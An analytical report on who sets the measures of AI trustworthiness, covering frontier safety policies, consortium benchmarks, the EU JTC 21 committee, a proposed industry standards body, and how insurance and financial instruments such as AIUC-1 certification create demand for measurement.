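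A measure can also spread because customers are tied to a platform. Suppose the electricity company has built its chatbot on a cloud platform that reports a privacy score. A rival platform uses a stricter privacy test, which would be worth $50,000 to the company, but moving would cost $300,000, so the company stays and keeps using the weaker score. If most customers are in this position, the weaker score becomes the norm. Nvidia's CUDA became a de facto standard in much the same way, because developers had written so much software for it that leaving was expensive. Customers don't build anything on top of a privacy score, so the score itself gives them less reason to stay than CUDA does, and it spreads only as far as the platform.

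Since September 2023, several developers have also published frontier safety policies, which describe how they will test their models for severe risks and what safeguards they will apply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one. Because the policies concern severe risks, they aren't meant to cover most of the trustworthiness properties on NIST's list, such as fairness.

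Developers have used quite different measures even for a severe risk, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's spring 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests) describes a trial in which people tried to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, also from spring 2025, reports the models' scores on sets of questions, including some on fixing laboratory procedures that had gone wrong, and compares them with the scores of scientists with PhDs.

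Anthropic's trial measured how much better people did with the model, while OpenAI's questions measured what the model knew, and neither result can be converted into the other. The trial more closely resembles the danger, but it needs human volunteers, and its averages had wide margins of error. The questions are easy to repeat for each new model, but a model that answers them well might still not help a beginner much.

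Whether a model exceeds a limit can also depend on whether the limit is written in percentage points or as a ratio. In Anthropic's trial, people with the model scored 38 percentage points higher than people without it, or about 2.5 times as high. If the people without the model had scored 50% and the others 88%, the gain would still have been 38 points, but the ratio would have been about 1.8. NIST's draft on measuring uplift is an attempt to agree on methods for such trials.

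Published safety policies have made it normal for AI developers to have one, but no single measure has become standard. Each developer chooses its own tests and limits, as firms do under ISO/IEC 42001, and can change both when it likes.

### Measures agreed in a consortium

A consortium could fix this by getting its members to use the same test. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Google's founding announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, promised work on technical evaluations and benchmarks, and a public library to support industry standards. The Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit with three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance research, and to help people share information. None of these mandates is to check whether members follow the practices, so the Forum helps develop standards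 but has little role in enforcing them.

AILuminate, which the consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, is much closer to a measurement standard. MLCommons, whose members include chipmakers, AI developers and universities, was already known for its tests of computing speed. A working group of company staff and academics wrote AILuminate. It sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and counts the unacceptable responses. Some prompts are secret to make the test harder to game.

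The chatbot then gets one of five grades. Most of the grade boundaries are relative to a reference system based on existing models, so whoever chooses that system sets most of the boundaries. A chatbot is "good", for example, if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable responses as the reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, "good" means a failure rate of 1% to 3%. If MLCommons later adopts a better reference that fails on 0.5%, a chatbot that fails on 1% drops from "good" to "fair" even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

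Grading chatbots against what the industry already achieves is a sensible way to keep a standard current, but it can't show whether the industry's usual failure rate is tolerable. AILuminate's top grade does have an absolute threshold, a failure rate below 0.1%, which no system met at launch. MLCommons published grades at that time for more than a dozen models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. This shows that a consortium can grade its own members' products with one test. But no law requires a grade, and a test that sends prompts one at a time reveals little about agents that act through software tools.

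Three of the Forum's founders now want a body with more power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

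The firms modeled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but that nobody has said what enforcement powers it would have. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. If firms could leave SAFA and no agency supervised it, it would have much less power over its members than FINRA has.

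The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself or how it would divide the work with NIST's centre, which already tests some. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of the reporting, adds that SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need an evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, would probably not be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

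Some people in the industry fear that measures controlled by large firms would create a barrier to entry. The fear is reasonable even if the tests are fair, because much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a firm's size. If an evaluation costs $5 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue on it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. The large developer could therefore gain an advantage from the evaluation even if it sincerely believed in it.

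### Experts on a formal committee

Unlike a consortium's standards, JTC 21's texts need approval from national standards bodies and then citation by the European Commission. But large firms are still well placed to write the first drafts. They already have internal policies on risk and testing, so they can submit text immediately when a working group calls for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, described the result: "Those who already have a policy can set the frame." Complying also costs a firm less if the final standard resembles its policy.

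Shrishak was speaking to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. In January 2025 it published the best-known count of who sits on JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 members:

| Affiliation | Members identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
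| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Seventy-eight members (55%) came from companies and consultancies. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms, and nearly a quarter were from American ones. Most European firms had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM each had four.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list for JTC 21, so the researchers built their own, mostly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added people whom other members' posts described as involved, and a few from conference biographies and similar pages. They couldn't confirm every person's membership. The list may overrepresent consultants, who can win clients by advertising a seat on JTC 21 and so have more reason than civil servants to mention it, though the researchers saw no reason to expect bias in who reports membership online.

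The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told the researchers that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, including everyone in the sample, then the sample missed 57 people. The corporate share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did. The count is good evidence that JTC 21 has many corporate experts, but it isn't enough to tell whether they are a majority.

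The European Commission has given two different answers on whether most of the experts come from industry. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), written that January, accepted that industry was the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. The Commission holds no official data on affiliations and gave no response rate. "Independents" may also include some of the people whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as consultants, and moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group would reverse the majority in its sample.

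The number of members a firm has on a committee is a poor guide to its influence, because few members write the standards. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five do the writing. Large firms can also join several national bodies through their local offices. One expert recalled that people from seven countries who backed the same view turned out to have the same manager. National delegations vote on JTC 21, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of them. Civil society groups that the EU funds to take part have no vote. Most of these accounts come from critics of the process or from anonymous sources, but JTC 21's chair at the time agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than nonprofits.

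There is also evidence against control by large AI firms. A small-business group leads the working group for the risk-management, quality-management and conformity-assessment standards. The consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group, and a trade-union representative has led the task group on inclusiveness since it began.

The best test of corporate control is a case where large firms wanted something others opposed. American technology firms pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality-management standard, according to one expert who sits on both that committee and the international one. A Microsoft employee was the editor of both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European project. But ISO/IEC 42001 treats risk as risk to the organisation, which the same expert said would let a firm weigh people's rights against its own profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC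 21 produced EN 18286 by going through it line by line and departing from it where the AI Act required.

The firms lost on the main point even though they edited the draft. The dispute still took more than a year, and the Commission's refusal decided the outcome more than any balance among the experts did. The people who write the draft probably have more influence where the Commission has no firm view, which may be the case for many technical details.

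### The Ombudsman's decision

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients and adopt rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission refused the last request, saying that its conflict-of-interest rules would exclude everyone who works for a provider of AI systems, along with their expertise.

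The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. The Ombudsman also stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage more of it.

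The decision clears the Commission of mishandling its job. It doesn't establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because the inquiry examined the Commission, not CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The suggestions ask the Commission to persuade the standards bodies, which can decline. The Commission has stronger tools, such as refusing to cite a standard, but Hennessy warns in *European standardization in flux* that using them to interfere could damage the legitimacy of European standard-setting as a whole.

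Publishing affiliations would be a more modest step. It would let outsiders see whether seven similar comments came from seven organisations or one, without excluding anyone's expertise.

### Providers who set their own standards

The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in June 2026 that providers would end up setting the standards even if nobody in industry lobbied for it. His argument, in Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, has four steps:

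- A law requires something general, such as accuracy or human oversight, and leaves the details to technical specifications.
- The specifications arrive late, or don't fit the systems in question.
- Each provider still has to document how its system complies, so it picks a measure and decides what result is acceptable.
- When someone sues or a regulator investigates, that documentation is the most detailed account of compliance available, and it becomes the working meaning of the law.

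Cofone blames a shortage of people who understand both law and engineering, underfunded standards bodies, and firms that prefer loose specifications. He judges a rule by whether a regulator can use it to assess a provider against something other than the provider's own choices.

American employment law has a rule that passes this test. Federal guidelines from 1978 define how to measure whether a hiring test disadvantages a group. Under these guidelines, a selection rate less than four-fifths of the highest group's is generally a warning sign. A hiring tool that selects 50% of one group and 30% of another has a ratio of 0.6, so an official can flag it without asking the vendor how it defines fairness. The guidelines also specify what kind of study can show that a test predicts job performance. As Cofone points out, they were written for paper-and-pencil tests, and nobody has written an equivalent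 for machine learning.

The first three steps are convincing and match what happened when the AI Act's standards were late. The last step is a prediction, because the Act's main duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet and no court has had to decide whether to accept a provider's own measure under them. A judge could hear other experts and reject the provider's documentation, and Cofone accepts that it may not survive review. His example of the Dutch tax authority, whose algorithm helped wrongly accuse about 26,000 families of benefits fraud, supports the need for an outside limit on errors. It is weaker evidence about AI firms, because the unchecked organisation was a public agency.

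Cofone focuses on missing standards, but some existing standards also fail his test. The European accuracy standard seems likely to let a provider choose its own metric and justify its own target. If so, regulators will still judge the provider largely against its own choices, and finishing the standards would only partly solve the problem he describes.

### Expertise and rivalry

Firms and their defenders reply that standards need people who know how AI systems work, and that most of those people work for firms. The European Commission adds that firms are also the main users of the standards, so it is reasonable for them to take part.

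Expertise is a good reason to let firms help write a test. For example, the testing company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, in October 2026. Scale had experts write 600 questions whose answers could serve both useful and harmful chemistry, then tested about 30 leading models on them. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Scale worked with NIST's centre, which chose the subject. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale's head of policy said that government must be the one to interpret the results and make the decisions.

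Here the firm supplies the expertise and the government decides what follows from the results. This seems a good division, but it involves conflicts of interest. Scale would like to build many more such tests, and Meta, whose models such tests may cover, bought 49% of the company in 2025. More importantly, expertise in measuring a risk doesn't determine how much of it other people should accept, so it justifies a much smaller role in choosing the threshold than in choosing the method.

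Rivals can also check one another, since a competitor has both the skill and the motive to notice a test that favors another firm. For example, a vendor whose chatbot has long conversations might propose counting privacy disclosures per message, which makes its product look better. A rival with shorter conversations would then have a reason to insist on counting per conversation. This check works when a choice helps one firm at another's expense, but not when the choice suits them all, as a loose threshold or a cheap audit usually does.

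The debate over who should oversee frontier models in the United States offers a test of both replies, because the large firms disagreed. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator. 李 reports that the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree on standards within the industry before it got more involved, and they turned to SAFA.

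All five companies have plenty of expertise, but they still disagreed about who should have authority over testing, which is a question about power and money as much as engineering. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and could lose business if regulation slowed those developers down. Meta might have had to follow rules that its competitors had shaped.

Meta and Nvidia checked their rivals by helping to stop three of them from getting official backing for a body that the three would have influenced heavily. But their opposition also removed the federal oversight, and no stricter or more neutral plan replaced it.

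The firms could all agree only to something much weaker. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. In December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, set themselves deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each will form a team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have "minimum internal standards" for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by the January date to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

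Each firm will therefore set its own standards. An auditor could find that all six companies comply while their models differ widely on the same risk. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. The process has at least been quick, since the signatories went from a text to dates in about two months, while JTC 21 needed years for one standard. A shared measure could still emerge if the auditors publish comparable results, but the commitments don't require this, and the firm with the worst results would have a strong reason to resist.

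Rivalry between AI firms seems to protect them from each other better than it protects the public. A measure that several rivals have accepted is probably not rigged in favour of one of them, which is useful, but it may well be easy for all of them to pass.

### Who holds the five powers

| Power | One firm's measure | A consortium's measure | A formal committee's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The firm | Member firms, sometimes with academics | Experts, many of them from firms; national bodies approve the text |
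| Revising | The firm, whenever it likes | Members | The committee; a new version needs a new citation to have legal force in the EU |
| Choosing assessors | The firm, which controls access and hires any auditor | SAFA would certify auditors; AILuminate's grades come from MLCommons | Providers assess many systems themselves; authorities approve outside bodies for some others |
| Setting consequences | The firm decides whether to release the model, and customers decide whether to buy it | Mostly customers; SAFA's powers are unsettled | Lawmakers and public authorities |
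| Hearing complaints | The firm | Not among SAFA's reported tasks | National authorities, and the Commission for objections to a standard |

Large firms have some power over how measures are written in every column, but they hold nearly all of the five powers only over their own measures. They may write much of a formal committee's standard, but a public authority can refuse to recognise it, as the Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001.

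Firm-led arrangements are weakest at handling complaints. A job applicant who thinks a hiring tool's fairness test is badly designed can ask the vendor to change it, or go to court. But neither the vendor nor a consortium of vendors has to hear the complaint, and the applicant isn't a customer who could switch to another vendor.

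## Insurance and tradeable instruments that depend on a measure

If an AI developer's safety test is too easy, the developer may lose little, but an insurer that relies on the test can lose millions because it has promised to pay when the system causes a covered loss. Investors take a similar risk if they buy a bond whose repayment depends on how a system behaves. Insurers and investors therefore have a reason to pay for a good measure even if no law requires one. If enough of them use the same measure, it becomes a de facto standard.

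Uncertainty alone costs money, even if nothing goes wrong. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, value a risky AI project with the formula

$$RAV=E(X)-\lambda\,\sigma(X)$$

where $E(X)$ is the expected return, $\sigma(X)$ is its standard deviation, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the buyer dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a hospital expects a system to earn it $1 million, with a standard deviation of $800,000 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. The project is worth $600,000 to the hospital. If a believable test result halved the uncertainty, the project would be worth $800,000, so the hospital would pay up to $200,000 for the result even if the test did nothing to improve the system. The formula leaves out harm to anyone else, unless someone adds it to the expected return.

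### What each instrument needs from a measure

In insurance, a client pays a premium and the insurer pays for covered losses. People don't normally trade the policies. The insurer needs a measure that predicts losses, but it doesn't have to understand why the measure works. For example, if companies that test their AI agents every month make fewer claims, the insurer can base premiums on how often a company tests.

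Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money, often for about three years, in return for a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, the issuer keeps some or all of the money. Investors can sell the bond to one another before it matures. Both sides need a trigger that nobody can manipulate, such as an earthquake's magnitude as reported by a government agency. Even such a trigger may not match the issuer's actual losses, a problem called basis risk. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update disabled computers around the world.

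Performance-linked debt is a loan or bond whose interest rate depends on a measured result. The Italian energy company Enel sold an early one in 2019 and later had to pay extra interest on several others because it missed an emissions target for 2023. The lender needs a measure that the borrower can improve only by performing better.

A tradeable credit is a unit of something, such as permission to emit one ton of pollution. Buyers don't inspect each credit before they pay, so all credits have to be worth the same.

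A measure that suits one instrument may not suit another. The number of complaints about a chatbot might predict an insurer's losses quite well, but it would be a bad trigger for a bond because the company could lower the number by making it harder to complain.

### When an assessment is worth its price to an insurer

Suppose an insurer covers a company's AI agent for up to $5 million a year, and any loss would use up the whole limit. If the chance of a loss is 2% a year, the insurer would pay $100,000 a year on average. A $30,000 assessment is worth buying if it leads the company to fix weaknesses and the chance drops to 1%, because expected losses then fall by $50,000. If the chance drops only to 1.8%, expected losses fall by $10,000, which is less than the assessment costs.

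In general, the assessment pays for itself when

$$L(p_0-p_1)>a$$

where $L$ is the limit, $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the chances of a loss before and after, and $a$ is the cost of the assessment. Here the chance has to fall by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The insurer counts only the losses it would pay for. Suppose the same failure would do $50 million of harm to the public. Spending $30,000 to cut its chance from 2% to 1.8% would then prevent $100,000 of expected harm, but the insurer would still refuse to pay. Some harms never lead to a claim. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool may never learn of the bias, so an insurer has little reason to measure it carefully.

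Insurers would also find it hard to tell whether an assessment has cut the chance of a loss by a full percentage point or by a fifth of one. The formula for comparing two failure rates shows that an insurer would need about 2,300 policy-years (one policy-year is one client insured for one year) with the assessment and the same number without it to reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance. It would need about 73,000 of each to distinguish 1.8% from 2%. An insurer with 500 clients in each group would need more than four years to distinguish 1% from 2%, and by then most of the clients' AI systems would be obsolete.

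Insurers can sell cover before they have this evidence, since they often rely on expert judgment for new risks. But without it, they can't tell from their own claims which of two competing standards predicts losses better, so one standard might win because it arrived first or cost less.

### A bond whose issuer controls the measure

Suppose an AI developer issues a $100 million catastrophe bond and can keep the entire sum if its models cause a specified disaster. If the chance of such a disaster is 1% a year, investors expect to lose $1 million a year. They accept interest of $2.5 million a year above the safe rate, which leaves an average profit of $1.5 million a year for taking the risk.

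If the 1% came from the developer's own tests and the true chance is 3%, the expected loss is $3 million a year, and investors lose an average of $500,000 a year while believing that they are making money. Their chance of losing the whole sum over three years is 8.7%, rather than the 3% they expected. They would be slow to discover the error, because 91% of such bonds would still reach the end of their term without a disaster.

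Investors who distrust the developer will charge interest for a 3% risk, which adds $2 million a year. If the developer's true risk is 1%, it overpays by that amount, and it would gain from hiring any independent tester that investors believed and that charged less. This gives good reason to expect tradeable instruments to create demand for a measure, since the safest issuers would pay for it. The same reasoning applies to signalling with certificates.

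Letting the developer control the trigger after the sale would be even worse, because the developer could keep $100 million by deciding that an event counted as a disaster.

A borrower with performance-linked debt has the opposite incentive, to report a good result. Suppose the interest on a $100 million bond rises by a quarter of a percentage point, or $250,000 a year, if an agent fails too often. If improving the agent would cost $2 million a year and tuning it to the test only $50,000, the borrower will choose the tuning.

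### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is the best precedent for a standard that insurers helped create. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, electrical engineer William Henry Merrill inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, many of which posed serious risks of shock and fire. In 1894 he opened a laboratory with money from two insurers' associations.

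Merrill started with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894. UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* dates UL's first safety standard, for fire doors, to 1903. So UL tested products for nine years before it published a standard, and it has since written more than 1,700. By 1912, the president of the national fire insurers' board was reporting that the laboratories' work "continues to grow in volume and usefulness", in a speech quoted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011).

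Several things probably helped. Fires were common, so insurers could learn from their claims. An engineer could test a switch or a door and expect the next one from the factory to behave much the same way. Insurers also shared the cost of research through their associations, so none had to pay alone for work that its rivals could use for free.

AI insurers have few of these advantages, though they could copy the shared funding. UL has begun to work on AI, and it is again testing before it has a full standard. UL 3115, published in October 2025, is an "outline of investigation" that sets safety criteria for AI-based products. UL Solutions, the UL enterprise's publicly traded certification business, wrote it because no UL Standard existed, and it may eventually become one. Customers submit documents showing how they built their systems, and UL Solutions emphasises continued monitoring and recertification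 because AI systems change.

### Sulphur dioxide allowances and carbon offsets

Tradeable credits have worked well when the law defined the measure first. In 1990, Congress created a market in allowances for sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. Each allowance let a power plant emit one ton, and the government limited the total. A plant that cut its emissions could sell its spare allowances to a plant that found cutting more expensive.

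The law required most of the plants to monitor their chimneys continuously and report the data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). If a monitor broke, the rules filled the gap in the data with an estimate. The longer the gap or the worse the monitor's record, the less the estimate favoured the plant, so a broken monitor could cost the owner money. Plants that emitted more than their allowances covered had to pay a penalty for every extra ton and make up the excess later.

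Emissions fell a great deal, though cheaper transport of low-sulphur coal also helped. Even after the market was working, it still depended on the government. Newer pollution rules cut the price of an allowance from more than $1,000 in late 2005 to less than $1 at the EPA's auction in 2012.

Carbon offsets have a much worse record. An offset project earns credits for the difference between its actual emissions and a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. A project that emits 60,000 tons against a baseline of 100,000 earns 40,000 credits. If emissions would have been 70,000 tons without the project, only 10,000 of those credits represent a real reduction. No monitor can measure the baseline. The seller gains from setting it too high, and a buyer who only wants cheap credits has little reason to object.

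In a 2024 review in *Nature Communications*, Probst and colleagues combined studies of more than 2,300 offset projects and estimated that less than 16% of their credits represented real emission reductions. Wind power projects showed no significant reduction, probably because developers would have built many of the wind farms anyway. The review covers about a fifth of the credits issued, so the rest of the market could be better or worse.

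Credits for AI trustworthiness would probably resemble carbon offsets. To award a credit for a harm that a safeguard prevented, someone would have to estimate how much harm the system would have done without it. Counting actual failures avoids this estimate, but failures of the same kind aren't interchangeable. For example, leaking the home address of someone in hiding can do more harm than leaking one already listed in a public directory. Trading would also be unfair for some properties. A hiring tool that discriminates against one group would still be unacceptable if its vendor bought credits from the vendor of a fairer tool.

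### AI insurance on sale

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold insurance on the performance of AI since 2018. A vendor promises its customer a certain level of performance, Munich Re assesses the model, and the policy pays if the model falls short. Munich Re has some experience of combining inspection with insurance through its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler, whose boiler inspections insurers and factory owners have relied on since the nineteenth century.

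Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. The policy can cover losses caused by a system that gets worse after the assessment. For example, it could pay if a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it but later answered only 85% correctly.

Policies like these create demand for measurement, but not necessarily for a common standard. The insurer cares whether a system performs as its vendor promised. A vendor that promises 80% accuracy and delivers 80% is a better risk than one that promises 95% and delivers 93%, even though the second vendor's product is more accurate. Each contract can use its own metric, so results don't have to be comparable across contracts.

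More insurers have entered the market in the past few months. In September, the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual-property policy (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for small and medium-sized businesses that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). Dedicated policies are becoming more common, but Snape (2026) finds in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that much of the risk still spans older kinds of insurance, such as cyber and professional liability.

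### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the clearest attempt to turn insurance into a standard for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties the price and availability of its liability cover to audit results, so a safer agent gets better terms (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025), and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

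The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's policies, documents and technical safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
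3. AIUC tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor examines the evidence and judges whether the vendor meets the standard.

AIUC then retests the agent every quarter. AIUC-1 is much closer to a measurement standard than ISO/IEC 42001 is, because it involves testing what an agent does. It would suit the electricity company's chatbot well, since the tests include checks for data leaks.

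ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get insurance backed by the certificate. Its certification included more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Since June 2026, certified companies have also been able to display the certificate on a public security registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit. BSI, one of the main certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, now also offers audits of AIUC-1's operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

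In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent" and for letting the vendor decide which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. A company could certify a harmless version of its chatbot and sell a riskier one, and a buyer would have to read the scope of the audit to notice. Zeltser also points out that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

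AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, authorises the auditors and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of credit-rating agencies, whose clients pay for their own ratings. AIUC also has a conflict of interest when it helps clients fix gaps that might otherwise keep them from getting its certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers from doing such consulting.

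AIUC's founders reply that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The strength of that incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent with a 2% chance of a $5 million loss. If AIUC bears the full loss, it expects to pay $100,000 and should turn the client away. If other insurers bear nine-tenths of the loss, AIUC expects to pay only $10,000 and can expect to profit from accepting the client.

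### Insurers that exclude AI

Insurers don't have to measure a risk if they can refuse to cover it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI. (This ISO is unrelated to the one behind ISO/IEC 42001.) The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI, and narrower ones remove only some of these. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the exclusions' definition of generative AI, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content or responses.

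Exclusion forms for generative AI spread quickly across the states. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia through the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that asked to exclude AI, and that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

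These records show what insurers may do, but it is less clear how many policies contain an exclusion. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an executive at the company that owns the Insurance Services Office said he did not know how many insurers were adopting exclusions. A lawyer expected them to spread to most kinds of cover, but thought some insurers would charge extra for AI risks instead, because broad exclusions would make their policies less attractive.

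An exclusion creates no direct demand for a measure of trustworthiness, because it applies however well the AI works. A building contractor who uses AI for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected to it, even if the tool had an excellent accuracy score. Exclusions can still create demand indirectly, by sending businesses to specialised insurers that assess the systems. The July count included no product from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the lost cover for contractors. Cowbell's policy suggests that this gap is starting to close for some small businesses.

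The lawsuits that worry insurers are often about something other than an AI system's trustworthiness. In a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, AI-related suits rose almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025, and patent and copyright claims made up 23% of the cases. A company can lose a copyright suit over its training data even if its model is reliable, secure and fair. To predict its losses, an insurer would have to measure legal exposure as well as trustworthiness, and might find legal exposure more useful.

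### Proposals for AI bonds and credits

Tradeable instruments for AI are much less developed than insurance. Tomei and colleagues suggest that large AI incidents may lead insurers to sell catastrophe bonds, which would pass part of the risk to investors. Nobody appears to have issued one for AI risk. The closest existing product is the catastrophe bond for cyber losses, which insurers have sold since 2023.

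| Instrument | Status for AI in December 2026 | What its value or payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Performance cover from Munich Re or Armilla | On sale | One system's promised or earlier performance |
| Liability cover linked to AIUC-1 | On sale | An audit and tests of the agent |
| Exclusions for generative AI | In force in many American filings | Whether AI contributed to the claim |
| Catastrophe bonds for AI incidents | Proposal | No agreed trigger |
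| Performance-linked debt for AI trustworthiness | No established market | No agreed target |
| Tradeable credits for AI trustworthiness | No established market | No agreed unit |

Alphabet, the parent company of the AI developer Google, used catastrophe bonds for earthquake insurance in 2020 (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Alphabet can't affect an earthquake's strength, but an AI developer would have far more control over its models and the evidence of what they had done. A bond for AI incidents would therefore need an outside body to decide whether the conditions for a payout had been met.

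### When insurance could make frontier AI safer

Trout mainly asks whether insurance could regulate frontier AI developers. Trout works at AIUC, which would benefit from more AI insurance, although AIUC didn't fund the research.

People take less care when someone else will pay for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Suppose insurance makes a developer less careful, which raises its yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 2.5%. Insurance has still helped if the insurer's conditions then cut that chance by one percentage point, to 1.5%, but it has made things worse if they cut it by only 0.2 points, to 2.3%.

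Trout first looks for reasons why developers would take too little care without insurance, because an insurer can only improve on bad incentives. He finds several:

- A developer can't lose more than it owns. If it has $10 billion and could cause $50 billion of damage, it has little financial reason to worry about the last $40 billion.
- Developers are racing for market share, and some believe that their survival depends on winning.
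- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can often use the results.
- One company's disaster would damage the reputation of the whole industry, but no company bears that full cost.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

All of these are worst for rare catastrophes. For everyday failures, customers complain and leave, so the market already provides some discipline.

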